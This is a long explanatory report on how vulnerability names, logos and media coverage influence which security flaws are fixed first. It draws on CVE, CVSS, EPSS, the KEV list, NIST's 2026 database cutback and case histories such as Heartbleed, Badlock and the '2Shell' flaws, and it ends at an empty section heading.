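# How names, headlines and social media affect which security flaws get fixed first

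## How is it decided which security flaw gets fixed first?

Vulnerability management is the work of finding, ranking and repairing weaknesses in computer systems before attackers can use them. These weaknesses, called vulnerabilities or flaws, can be in software or hardware, and may let an attacker do anything from crashing a program to taking over a machine. More flaws become public every day than anyone can repair promptly, so software makers and the security teams who run the software have to choose which to fix first. Severity scores, statistical forecasts and official lists of flaws that attackers have already used are meant to guide that choice. Publicity also affects it. A few flaws get a memorable name, a logo and press coverage, while the rest have little more than an identifier such as CVE-2026-33824.

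Several groups handle a security flaw before it is fixed, and each has its own backlog. Publicity can have different effects depending on which group it reaches.

### From discovery to installation

Brotli is a compression format that Google developed to make web pages load faster. In October 2026, a flaw in its decoder, the code that unpacks compressed data, became public. An attacker could use specially made Brotli data to make a program's decoder write outside its allotted memory, which might crash the program, leak data or let the attacker run code. Codex Security, OpenAI's AI tool for finding flaws, disclosed the flaw, according to OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026).

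The person who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainers (the people who look after the code) privately first, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier assigned by a numbering authority. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya report in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) that there were 506 of these authorities in February 2026, including vendors, software projects and national response teams. The number is "reserved" at first. The authority publishes the record once it has confirmed the flaw and filled in details such as the affected products and the fixed version. In *Re* (2026), a mailing-list reply, the security company Securin, which is one of these authorities, promised a number within 24 hours. It asks for the full details only when a fix is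 available, and publishes within 48 hours of getting them.

The order sometimes varies. Ullrich reports in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026) that the security firm Searchlight Cyber announced a serious WordPress flaw in July 2026 under the name "wp2shell" before it had a CVE number. Ullrich adds that many flaws in WordPress plugins never get one. If somebody breaks the agreed silence, MITRE, the numbering authority of last resort, may publish the record at once to help defenders.

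Google released fixed versions of Brotli on 21 October, according to the dates in the Japanese news report *圧縮ソフト「Brotli」に深刻な欠陥 米政府が悪用を確認、Node.jsなどに影響* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That fixed Google's copy of the decoder. But the decoder is small and easy to reuse, and programmers had copied it into language runtimes, database engines, font renderers and much other software. Each copy needs its own fix. Node.js, a widely used system for running web servers, issued one. On 22 October, OpenSourceMalware showed that two Python packages contained the same decoder. Microsoft followed on 25 October with an unscheduled update to its .NET platform, as reported in Security NEXT's *Google製「Brotliデコーダ」の脆弱性、幅広い環境に影響か* (2026).

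The last stage is installing the fix on the affected machines, which takes more than a download. A running program keeps the old decoder until somebody restarts it, and a container (a program packaged together with its libraries) keeps it until somebody rebuilds the package, according to Broccoli2Shell (2026), an anonymous website about the flaw. Node.js 20, 23 and 25 were no longer supported and got no fix, so people still running them had to move to a newer version. The security company Previdian first saw attempts to exploit the flaw on 27 October, six days after Google's fix, according to its *CVE-2026-111497 Exploitation Attempts Observed*.

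### Separate queues

So the same flaw sat in at least three queues: that of the Brotli maintainers, that of every vendor whose product contained a copy, and that of every security team that ran one of those products. Publicity may speed up one queue without affecting another. It can hardly affect a private report that outsiders do not know about. Once the notice is out, headlines about Node.js may well get a security team to update Node.js the same afternoon. But they do not get Brotli fixed in a font renderer whose developers have forgotten that it contains a copy, and the security team has no fix to install there until someone writes one.

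The maintainers' queue is changing fastest. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the curl project, which maintains a common data-transfer tool, has accepted private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity since 26 October 2026. Less severe flaws go straight onto a public page, where more people can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years fell below high severity, so most of its flaws no longer go through a private stage.

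Vendors often work to fixed timetables. Determinate Systems, which supplies packaged software, sets itself deadlines of 7, 15, 45 and 90 days for critical, high, medium and low flaws, according to its *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard*. A headline does not affect these deadlines unless it changes the severity rating or persuades someone to fix the flaw ahead of others. Other vendors release many fixes at once. Security NEXT's headlines from the same weeks include 1,295 fixes in Oracle's quarterly update and 353 in a single Chrome release. A customer who rushes to install such an update because of one famous flaw also fixes the obscure ones in it.

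The growing number of flaws also affects some teams more than others. A mid-year forecast covered in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) predicts roughly double the work for teams that maintain code and a steady load for teams that patch live systems. In both cases, the scarce resource is people to verify what AI tools find.

### How many flaws, and how many matter

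The number of flaws published in 2026 passed that forecast of 65,632 in September, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset that runs to 5 December 2026. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) had already raised the forecast for the year from the 43,757 predicted in February. Epoch AI's dataset has 106,057 CVE records published from January to November, two and a half times the 42,369 published in the same months of 2025. The rate rose from 138 a day in January to about 574 a day in November, when 17,223 were published.

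Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and attacks, attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that major vendors and open-source projects disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview in April.

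Some of the volume comes from how bugs are recorded. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, assigns CVE numbers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug", and accepts that some of its entries are not real vulnerabilities. It was the third-largest publisher of CVE records in 2025, according to Jericho (2026). A two-and-a-half-fold rise in records therefore does not mean an equal rise in the danger from software.

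Nor can anyone read the volume off the numbers themselves. CVE-2026-111497 looks like the 111,497th flaw of 2026, but by the end of October, ten days after Google's fix, the programme had published only 88,834 records that year. Authorities reserve numbers in blocks ahead of need, and some of those numbers stay unused for a time or end up rejected as duplicates or mistakes. (GCVE, an alternative scheme with European roots, advertises that its members need not request blocks from a central authority.)

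Attackers use only a small part of all this. How small depends on who is counting:

- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 1,513 flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the KEV list, in February 2026. Akhoundali and colleagues put the number of all CVE records at 332,207, so that is about 0.5%.
- VulnCheck's larger list had 4,599, or 1.4%. Cornelißen reports that the share has stayed near 1.4% through the flood of 2026.
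- The makers of a forecasting system called EPSS see signs of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws every month, out of some 239,000 with severity scores. That comes to about 5%, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

The figures differ mostly because the sources use different standards of evidence. CISA requires credible proof of exploitation before it lists a flaw, while the EPSS data also include traces that security software picks up automatically. All three figures count only known exploitation, so they miss attacks that nobody detected. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the number of published records rises when more organisations gain the right to issue identifying numbers, without any matching rise in attacks. This is a good reason not to read much into small changes in the percentage.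 Even so, somewhere between one flaw in two hundred and one in twenty is known to have been exploited, and a team that chooses well can skip or postpone fixing most of the rest.

But it has less time to choose than it used to. VulnCheck's median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen.

### What the scores and lists measure

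The oldest common measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores how severe a flaw could be from 0 to 10. The score reflects factors such as how complex the attack is and what access the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more count as critical. CVSS does not estimate whether anyone will exploit the flaw. It also does little to separate flaws when so many score high. In Epoch AI's data, 7,995 of November's records were high or critical, more than 260 a day. Scorers also disagree, as when GitHub rated the Brotli flaw critical, at 9.2, and Node.js rated it high.

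The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It produces a new estimate every day for each published CVE record. The first version, from 2018, used 16 variables and fit in a spreadsheet. The third used about 1,500, and the fourth added mentions of flaws on hundreds of websites.

Empirical Security, the company that now develops EPSS, compared the two approaches on precision, the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, and recall, the share of exploited flaws that the method flags. A rule of "fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more" flags 50.7% of all scored flaws, roughly 121,000 of them. It catches 74.6% of those exploited in the following month, but its precision is about 6%. When EPSS is set to catch about the same share, it flags 6% of flaws, around 14,000, with a precision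 of 47%. These are the developer's own figures, tested against exploitation data that it collects, so they may overstate EPSS's advantage somewhat, but the gap is wide enough that EPSS would still be ahead even if they overstated it considerably.

EPSS also has limitations. Akhoundali and colleagues point out that some of its data are not public, that it probably favours network attacks because those are easier to detect, and that it cannot score a flaw before the CVE record is published.

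The KEV list, which CISA started in November 2021, contains flaws with evidence of past attacks and does not rank them. US federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a set date, and many other organisations follow the list voluntarily. Staff update it by hand, mostly on working days, so it can be out of date. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, says the list mainly reflects what the US government can see.

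Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which the user's answers to a few questions lead to a course of action rather than a score. For many flaws, CISA supplies three of the answers: whether the flaw has no known exploit, a published proof of concept (code that shows the flaw is real) or active exploitation; whether an attacker could automate the attack; and whether success brings partial or total control. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 of June 2026 works in much the same way for federal agencies. According to Cornelißen, an agency asks whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether attackers can fully automate the attack and how much control they would gain. The answers set the deadline for fixing the flaw. In the most serious cases, the agency has three days and must also check whether an intruder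 has already got in.

Since these tools measure different things, a flaw can rank high on one and low on another. In April 2026 Microsoft patched CVE-2026-33824, which affects the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections and has a CVSS score of 9.8. It joined the KEV list of attacked flaws only on 18 August, four months later, according to SANS, a security training organisation. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reported that CISA added a flaw in SAP's business software to the list on 20 November. That flaw had a medium CVSS score of 6.5. The three other flaws that CISA added that day all scored 9.8, and federal agencies had the same three days to deal with all four. A team that ranked flaws only by severity would have put the SAP flaw behind all 7,995 of November's high and critical records. Brotli was easier to prioritise because it had a CVSS score of 9.2, an EPSS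 estimate of 88% and a place on the KEV list.

### The cutback at the National Vulnerability Database

Many teams do not gather this information themselves. They have long relied on the National Vulnerability Database, a free service of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST analysts added a severity score, a list of affected products and other details to bare CVE records. NIST calls this enrichment and used to aim to do it for every flaw.

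On 15 April 2026 it gave up that aim. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that the backlog kept growing even though its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth telling a conference that day, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." Later figures support Booth's statement, since a full year's work at the 2025 pace would cover about 40% of the records published from January to November 2026.

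NIST now prioritizes three groups of flaws, according to IT Pro: those on the KEV list, which it aims to handle within one business day; those in software that the federal government uses; and those in software that counts as critical under Executive Order 14028. Every other flaw still appears in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the authority that numbered the flaw has already supplied one. Many flaws therefore have only that authority's score, and the authority is often the vendor of the faulty product. In Epoch AI's data, 1,493 of November's records had no CVSS score at all.

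NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some flaws with serious effects. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular flaw, which it will do as resources allow. The chance that a flaw outside the three prioritised groups gets analysed therefore depends partly on whether someone notices it and asks.

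## How do names, logos and headlines move a flaw up the queue?

Announcing a flaw with a name, a logo and a website took off in April 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that websites use to encrypt their traffic. An attacker who sent a server a short, specially made request could read chunks of its memory, including passwords and private keys. Millions of servers had the flaw (Grooten, 2016, *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names*). Researchers at Google and at the security company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time.

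Codenomicon's engineers first called the flaw by its number, CVE-2014-0160. On Saturday 5 April, a developer named Ossi Herrala suggested "Heartbleed", because the fault was in an OpenSSL extension called Heartbeat and information was bleeding out of the memory. A colleague bought the address heartbleed.com the same day. The company added a logo of a bleeding heart and an FAQ, and put the site online on Monday 7 April, after OpenSSL had released a fix. Codenomicon's chief executive, David Chartier, said the company wanted the news to reach well beyond security insiders (Los Angeles Times, *How and why the 'Heartbleed' bug got its name*, 2014). eWeek pointed out that OpenSSL's own notice did not use the name.

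Some researchers disliked that Codenomicon had registered a web address for the flaw before reporting it to OpenSSL. Domain records that Solar Designer posted to the oss-security mailing list showed that the company registered the address on 5 April. Finland's national cyber security centre reported the flaw to OpenSSL on Codenomicon's behalf only on 7 April. On the same list, Michal Zalewski called it "somewhat perplexing" that the company had found time for a "vanity domain" first. The delay probably did little harm in this case. Sovanto (2014), who worked on the Finnish side, recalled that Neel Mehta of Google had already told OpenSSL, and that OpenSSL published that evening because it suspected a leak. But a finder who is busy preparing a launch has a reason to delay the report, and in another case nobody else may have warned the maintainers.

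The Heartbleed site drew nearly 4.3 million visits, and Twitter users posted the name nearly 700,000 times in less than two weeks, according to G5 Cyber Security's *The Marketing of Heartbleed*. Kalzumeus' *What Heartbleed Can Teach the OSS Community About Marketing* (2014), which appeared two days after the announcement, attributed part of the launch's success to having one obvious page to link to. Heartbleed.com was first, looked professional and had all the information, so it became the standard explanation of the flaw.

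### From Shellshock to Badlock

The next famous name, Shellshock, began as a joke. In September 2014 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Bash, a shell (a program that carries out typed commands) common on Unix systems. Davi Ottenheimer remarked on Twitter that a flaw is "not big until there's a logo", and Andreas Lindh replied with a logo and the name, according to Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands*. According to Grooten, the academic researchers who named flaws such as POODLE and DROWN in this period had no interest in marketing either.

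Security companies soon took up the habit of naming flaws. In 2015 CrowdStrike announced a flaw it called Venom, and Fortune reported that a "serious computer bug shatters cloud security". The alarm faded as more experts looked at the flaw, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What the security industry can learn from the World Health Organization*. By then, IBM's Pamela Cobb had written of "designer vulnerabilities", and the security company Trustwave had called such flaws "celebrity" vulnerabilities.

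The backlash came with Badlock in 2016. Stefan Metzmacher, an employee of the German IT services company SerNet, had found the flaw in Windows and in Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. SerNet announced the flaw three weeks before there was any fix. SerNet's *Severe bug announcement* (2016) gave the name, a website and a date, 12 April, but no technical details. It also mentioned upcoming fixes for SAMBA+, a SerNet product.

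On 12 April, administrators learned that an attacker would normally have to be inside the victim's network already. From there the attacker could impersonate users or take file servers offline. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below critical. The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* (2016) called it "Sadlock" and warned that people might take the next serious named flaw less seriously as a result. It quoted Michael Gorelik of the security company Morphisec, who complained that three weeks of speculation had drawn attention away from dozens of truly severe flaws.

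SerNet replied that a name creates awareness and also works as an identifier. It had a point about identification, because Badlock covered nine CVE numbers across Samba and Windows, and an administrator could more easily tell colleagues about one name than nine numbers.

In January 2018, researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of processor chips. Dark Reading's *When Perceived Cybersecurity Risk Outweighs Reality* calls the attention they received unprecedented. It reports that news stories about them ran daily at first and continued all year as more variants emerged.

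### The "2Shell" names

In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs, became known as Log4Shell. To "get a shell" on someone else's computer means to gain the ability to run commands on it. The flaw was easy to exploit and present in a great many products, and attackers used it on a huge scale. In March 2022 the security company UpGuard borrowed the ending when it gave the name Spring4Shell to a flaw in Spring, a framework for Java programs. Text4Shell followed in October, although the researcher who found that flaw had reported it quietly and without a website.

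Both examples come from *2 Shell 2 Furious*, a website that makes fun of the habit with a timeline of fourteen "Shell" names, starting with Shellshock. Nine of them date from between 17 July and 25 October 2026. According to the timeline, the AI tool that found XSS2Shell, a flaw in WordPress, also chose its name. Other words are more common than "shell" in flaw names. shellsharks (2026), who posts about security on the social network Mastodon, counted 45 names with "bleed", 37 with "jack", 33 with "pwn" (slang for taking over a machine) and 30 with "shell".

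The shared ending wrongly suggests a family of related attacks. useKevin (2026), in *[資訊安全] React2Shell、PHP2Shell、Node2Shell 是什麼？*, explains that the names cover more than ten separate flaws with quite different causes. Some are far easier to exploit than others. Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, picks out Log4Shell, React2Shell and WP2Shell as flaws that deserved the alarm, because the attacks had almost no preconditions and could compromise machines in bulk.

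The research firm Calif published Java4Shell in November 2026. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, describes it as a flaw in the code that Java uses to decode Base64, a common text format. An attacker can make the decoder overwrite memory but cannot choose what it writes there. The server must have a fairly recent Java version and one of certain newer processors, and the faulty code comes into use only after the decoder has run about 10,000 times. Calif built a working attack, but had to make a custom version for each target.

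The similar name could even lead people to look in the wrong place. Security teams dealt with Log4Shell by searching their programs for a faulty library. Java4Shell is in the Java runtime itself, so tools that check a program's libraries do not find it, and teams have to replace the runtime on every machine and in every container. In Decipher's podcast *Outages, Patches, and 2Shell Hell*, recorded that week, the hosts thought that people panicked at such names because they remembered Log4Shell.

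The Brotli flaw, by contrast, had too many names. The security company Imperva called it Node2Shell, and Aikido, another security company, called it HTTP2Shell. Then came Broccoli2Shell and finally Tenable's Brotli2Shell, according to shellsharks. useKevin adds a fifth, Python2Shell, and warns that people who rely on the nickname may update only Node.js or only the Python packages.

### What finders gain

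A name and a website for a flaw cost very little and can greatly benefit the company behind them. Codenomicon sold tools for testing software, and Chartier said afterwards that Heartbleed had "helped get our name out" and helped people understand what the company did. SerNet publicised a flaw in Samba while selling support for it, which The Register called "not a particularly good look".

Individual researchers also benefit from naming flaws. Lachlan Davidson and Sylvie Mayer found and named React2Shell, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. On his GitHub profile, lachlan2k, Davidson welcomes visitors who have come because of React2Shell and offers them the services of Carapace, a security consultancy in New Zealand.

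Mayer, who was 20 at the time, tells the rest of the story on sylvie.fyi. After Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, React's developer, the two spent the days before the announcement listing companies that pay rewards for reported flaws and checking which were vulnerable. Most of Mayer's reward money came from a contest that began two days after the announcement. The hosting company Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way of getting the attack past its firewall. It paid for 23, including five from Davidson and Mayer, who received $250,000 between them.

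They would have earned that money whatever the flaw was called, because Vercel was paying people to test its defences against a very dangerous attack. The name matters more afterwards, because a possible client or employer will remember React2Shell more easily than CVE-2025-55182.

A company can also benefit from naming a flaw it didn't find. OpenAI's tool disclosed the Brotli flaw, but Imperva coined the name Node2Shell, and anyone who then searched for that name was likely to find Imperva's article. By October 2026, according to useKevin, security companies were racing to register "2shell" web addresses.

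Ryan Seguin, a research engineer at Tenable, has described the years after Heartbleed as a "gold rush", in which researchers competed to find a flaw worthy of a good article and "a dazzling web page". He called this an anecdotal impression, and said that researchers' move to Twitter and higher payments from companies for reported flaws were also causes. Axios reports cases in which people apparently exaggerated named flaws to move share prices.

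A name does not guarantee headlines. Shah complains that the mainstream media now spread stories about flaws that are impractical to exploit on a large scale, and counts PHP2Shell among them, while Ward (2026), in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*, complains that the press hardly covered PHP2Shell at all. But naming a flaw takes almost no time or money, and none of these rewards depends on how many machines attackers later break into, so finders have a reason to name any flaw they find.

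### From headline to work order

Cobb (2015) imagined a security manager stuck in a lift for five minutes with a chief executive who had heard about "the latest Heartbleed" over coffee that morning. In *Handling High-Profile Vulnerabilities*, Zeltser (2026) describes facing similar questions as a chief information security officer (CISO). Whenever a flaw became famous, a colleague would pass on the headline and ask whether the company was affected, or a customer's security team would send a questionnaire asking whether the company had installed the fix.

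Zeltser recommends a short routine for answering. The team first checks whether the company runs the affected product, in the affected version and configuration. Often it does not, and the investigation ends there. If it does, the team works out whether an attacker could realistically reach the flaw, since a blocked port or disabled feature may prevent it. The team then adjusts the vendor's severity rating to the company's circumstances. Finally, it either assigns someone to fix the flaw by a set date or decides that no action is needed. It reports the result to executives in a one-page brief, which also lists what the team does not yet know.

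When people ask whether a firm is affected by a well-known flaw, somebody has to find out and write an answer, even if the answer is no. An obscure flaw creates no such work, because nobody outside the security team has heard of it. If the firm is affected, the questions give it a reason to fix the flaw that has little to do with the risk of an attack. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software security company Veracode, told Axios that firms without a mature process for setting priorities put named flaws first. They expect questions from customers and partners, and "they want to be seen as on top of the issue".

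The closest thing to a study of this pressure comes from Tenable, which sells software for managing flaws. As part of longer interviews with CISOs and security analysts after the headlines of 2018, it asked, "Has news coverage of vulnerabilities impacted your work? If so, how?" Most interviewees said that coverage had disrupted their normal work in some way, according to Tenable's *Stop the Presses*, published in 2019. Their most common examples were Meltdown and Spectre, and a flaw in Apache Struts 2, a framework for building web applications.

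Tenable's summary does not give the number of people interviewed, but a Dark Reading article that seems to draw on the same interviews mentions a dozen CISOs, analysts and other security professionals, all anonymous. Some had executives who demanded fixes for Meltdown and Spectre in as little as 15 days, although vendors had not yet released them. One recalled "a whole bunch of panic" and a lot of confusion about the risks. Security teams had to spend time explaining why the deadline was impossible, and for some, regular patching was disrupted.

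The Struts 2 flaw, by comparison, became public in August 2018 along with a fix, and it let attackers run their own code on a server. The article considers it a more tangible risk than Meltdown and Spectre, yet only a few of the organisations gave it much attention at executive level. The article suggests that a software flaw seemed less novel than a hardware one, and that people were tired after the earlier two. Either explanation may be true, but two cases and a dozen people are too few to tell which. The article also judges the panic over Meltdown and Spectre partly by the lack of any exploitation in the wild, which the executives could not have known in January.

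Help Net Security's *How mainstream media coverage affects vulnerability management* adds details from the interviews, which the Tenable analyst Claire Tills conducted. Teams sometimes welcomed a famous flaw that was easy to fix, even if it was not critical, because a quick "win" would show the organisation their worth. Fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, by contrast, came out slowly and some caused new problems, and many teams decided to install fixes more slowly in future. Publicity for one flaw may therefore have delayed repairs of others long after the coverage ended. However, the interviewees said they had become better at judging risk, explaining it to executives and working with other departments.

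Tenable concluded that media coverage does not measure how critical a flaw is, because journalists report what is interesting, but it did not advise teams to ignore the coverage. A famous flaw can damage a company's reputation with customers and regulators even if it is technically minor, and Tills thought teams had to accept that such a flaw "might require action". On this view, fixing a famous flaw early can be reasonable if the company knows it is protecting its reputation rather than defending against attackers.

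Security teams also follow the news themselves. Tenable gives the example of CVE-2019-3396, a flaw in Confluence, a program that companies use for shared documents. Its maker, Atlassian, published a fix on 20 March 2019, but the media did not cover the flaw until exploit code and attacks had appeared. In that case, coverage was a late but fairly good sign of danger. News coverage was already becoming a less reliable sign, because by 2019 the media covered nearly every noteworthy flaw.

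These interviews are good evidence that the pressure exists, since the people describing it had experienced it themselves. They cannot show how common it is, because the sample was tiny and Tenable had an interest in the answer. It advised CISOs to use data that puts each flaw in context, which is close to what it sells. Seven years later, Tenable named a flaw itself, calling it Brotli2Shell.

Publicity can also change which flaws vendors, the companies that write the fixes, work on first. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors coordinate, observes in *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* that attention to a named flaw can force vendors to reorder their cases and move staff to the famous one. It advises vendors to give the press and their users an accurate account of the flaw so that people worry about the right amount. Trying to suppress the story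 usually makes it bigger.

### The dispute over names

Names are easier to use than CVE numbers. Grooten, who writes about security, likes names and logos because readers recognise a name far more easily than a number, and a logo is useful in an article or a conference talk. Numbers are also easy to get wrong. Axios points out that someone could easily confuse CVE-2019-0123 with CVE-2019-0132. The shellsharks post that mocked the four names for the Brotli flaw gave its number as CVE-2026-11497, which is one digit short. In 2014 the Los Angeles Times wrongly told its readers that the number CVE-2014-0160 referred to the line of code containing the flaw.

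A name can also come with useful information. The jokey Broccoli2Shell website, which shows a head of broccoli with a "9.2 Critical" sticker, listed the fixed versions, warned that updating certain related packages would not help, and searched GitHub for projects with their own copies of the faulty decoder. It also told readers not to wait for their scanning tools. The official CVE record named Google's version of the code but not the Python packages, so several common scanners did not reliably flag those packages at first, and anyone who relied on the CVE number alone could have missed them.

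The main objection to names is that whoever finds a flaw can choose a name and decide how much to promote it without having to show that the flaw is severe. Miessler (2016) objects for a different reason in *The Real Problem With Naming Vulnerabilities*, arguing that companies already know they should install fixes promptly and that one that waits for a themed website before acting "is doomed". This is sound advice for a company that can install every fix, but it doesn't help a team that has to postpone most of them and needs a reason to choose one flaw over another.

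Critics also worry that defenders will stop listening, a concern The Register raised after Badlock. Shah fears that the stunts of autumn 2026 have tired defenders and will slow their reaction to a flaw that really does threaten the whole internet. Between The Hacks' *Black October* makes the same complaint about that month's emergency warnings, although it considers the Brotli and PHP flaws serious. Fatigue can also count against particular flaws, and Packet Storm's *CERT CC Launches Twitter Bot To Give Security Bugs Names* reports that people have played down some major ones just because they had names. All of this is plausible, but the critics offer only impressions and no measurements of how quickly tired defenders react.

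Cris Thomas of IBM thinks that naming flaws "reeks of marketing", but he told Axios that his team rarely found Heartbleed in clients' systems any more, while it still constantly found old Windows flaws known by their bulletin numbers. This suggests that names get flaws fixed, though one team's experience doesn't prove it.

CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether named flaws are good or bad for internet security. The word comes from a Taoist parable in which a farmer says "maybe" each time his neighbours call an event good or bad luck, first when his horse runs away and later when it comes back with others.

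In the autumn of 2020, CERT/CC tried to keep the benefits of names without sensationalizing flaws. It built Vulnonym, a program that gave each new CVE number a two-word name and posted it on Twitter. According to SecurityWeek, the program pairs an adjective with a noun from Wiktionary word lists in categories such as animals, plants and objects in space. It chooses the words without regard to the flaw's severity, using the Cantor depairing function, which turns each whole number into a different pair of whole numbers. The number 160, for example, becomes 10 and 7, which would point to adjective 10 and noun 7.

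Leigh Metcalf, the researcher who presented Vulnonym, accepted that people remember names better than numbers. But Metcalf argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* that not every named flaw is severe, and that discoverers often use sensational names to draw attention to their work. Vulnonym's names were meant to give no indication of how much anyone should fear a flaw.

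Vulnonym's random word pairing caused its own problems, such as the early name "Suggestive Bunny", which made it into a headline. Ctrl blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* contrasted the results with the project's promise that no name would be sensational, scary or offensive.

Finders would have had little reason to use even a perfect word list. They want a name that makes their flaw stand out, and a name can't do that if every flaw has one. A 2015 suggestion that the industry adopt the World Health Organization's rules for naming diseases, which call for plain descriptions that do not exaggerate, faces the same difficulty. Axios called it a neat idea that will never happen. According to Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020), CERT/CC fully expected researchers to keep naming their own flaws and did not intend Vulnonym to replace those names.

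## Are named flaws fixed sooner than unnamed ones?

No published study seems to match named flaws with similar unnamed ones and compare how quickly people fixed them. Researchers have measured repairs of a few famous flaws, above all Heartbleed and Log4Shell, and security companies have made some rough comparisons. Other researchers deliberately avoid famous flaws. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a study of how system administrators discuss updates online, uses a little-known Microsoft update. It says that the "media frenzy" around flaws like Meltdown and Spectre changes how people behave and attracts extra posters who drown out the administrators.

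### The Heartbleed scans

In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked the repair of that flaw across the internet for two months. They sent each server a Heartbeat request with no content and a stated length of zero. A repaired server ignores this request, while a vulnerable one replies with a little random padding, so the test could identify vulnerable servers without reading private data from their memory. From 9 April, two days after the flaw was announced, they regularly scanned the Alexa Top 1 Million, a list of the most visited websites, and random 1% samples of all public internet addresses. A bug in their scanner recorded servers as safe when the test timed out. They estimated the resulting error at between 6.5% and 10.5%, so their counts of vulnerable servers are a little low.

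Nobody had counted the vulnerable servers beforehand. The team estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted (HTTPS) sites in the top million were vulnerable at the start. For the upper figure, the team assumed that every site with the Heartbeat extension and an affected type of server software was vulnerable. For the lower one, it counted only sites on affected software that also supported newer encryption features, which OpenSSL had introduced together with Heartbeat.

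By 9 April the share was down to 11.5%. If the estimates are right, the owners of between half and four-fifths of the vulnerable sites had dealt with the flaw within two days. The owners of the biggest sites acted even faster. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but 22 hours after the announcement only five still were. In separate scans of the whole public internet, Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) counted 1.76 million vulnerable servers on 10 April and 1.47 million on 13 April, a drop of 17% in three days that included a weekend.

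Repairs among the top million sites nearly stopped after about two weeks, and on 4 June 3.1% of those using HTTPS were still vulnerable. Among all public HTTPS servers, the vulnerable share fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same eight weeks. More than half of the vulnerable servers were on ten networks, and when several hosting companies updated their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. A few companies' decisions can therefore noticeably change a graph of millions of servers, so small differences between two such graphs may not reflect differences in public awareness.

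Installing the new OpenSSL was only part of the repair. An attacker might already have copied a site's private key, so the owner also needed to create a new key, get a new certificate (the file that vouches for the site's identity) and revoke the old one. Of the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had installed the fix a month later, but only 10.1% had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, only 19% revoked the old certificate, and 14% kept the old key, which made the new certificate pointless. These figures describe the slower owners, since the most careful had probably done everything before the first scan. Installing the fix and replacing the certificate received the same publicity, so something else must explain the gap between them, probably the extra work and the uncertainty about whether anyone had stolen the key.

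### The notification experiment

On 24 April 2014, the same team scanned the whole public internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. It excluded printers, cameras and similar devices, which their owners probably could not update, and the machines of two organisations that do not manage their customers' servers. For the remaining 150,000 or so, it looked up each network's contact address for abuse reports. It split the contacts at random into two groups. The first group got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide, and the second got the same email on 7 May.

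Durumeric and colleagues counted a contact as having started repairs once at least one machine on its list was safe. After a day, 20.6% of the group emailed first had started, against 10.8% of the group not yet emailed. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the first group's rate was 47% higher. The second group caught up after it was emailed, and both levelled off at around 57%.

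Since chance alone decided who got the email first, the email almost certainly caused the difference. This is the firmest conclusion that any result about Heartbleed supports, but it concerns private messages. Both groups had already seen three weeks of the same headlines. Seventeen of the operators who replied also filled in a short survey, and all of them had known about Heartbleed and done some repairs before the email arrived. They mostly said that the machines still vulnerable were servers they did not control directly or ones their own scans must have missed. A list of addresses helped these operators, who would have gained little from more publicity.

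Fame may still have helped indirectly. Operators might well delete an unexpected email from a university about a flaw they had never heard of, and the team wondered whether Heartbleed's "infamy" was a precondition for the response. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with an obscure flaw.

### Heartbleed beside less famous flaws

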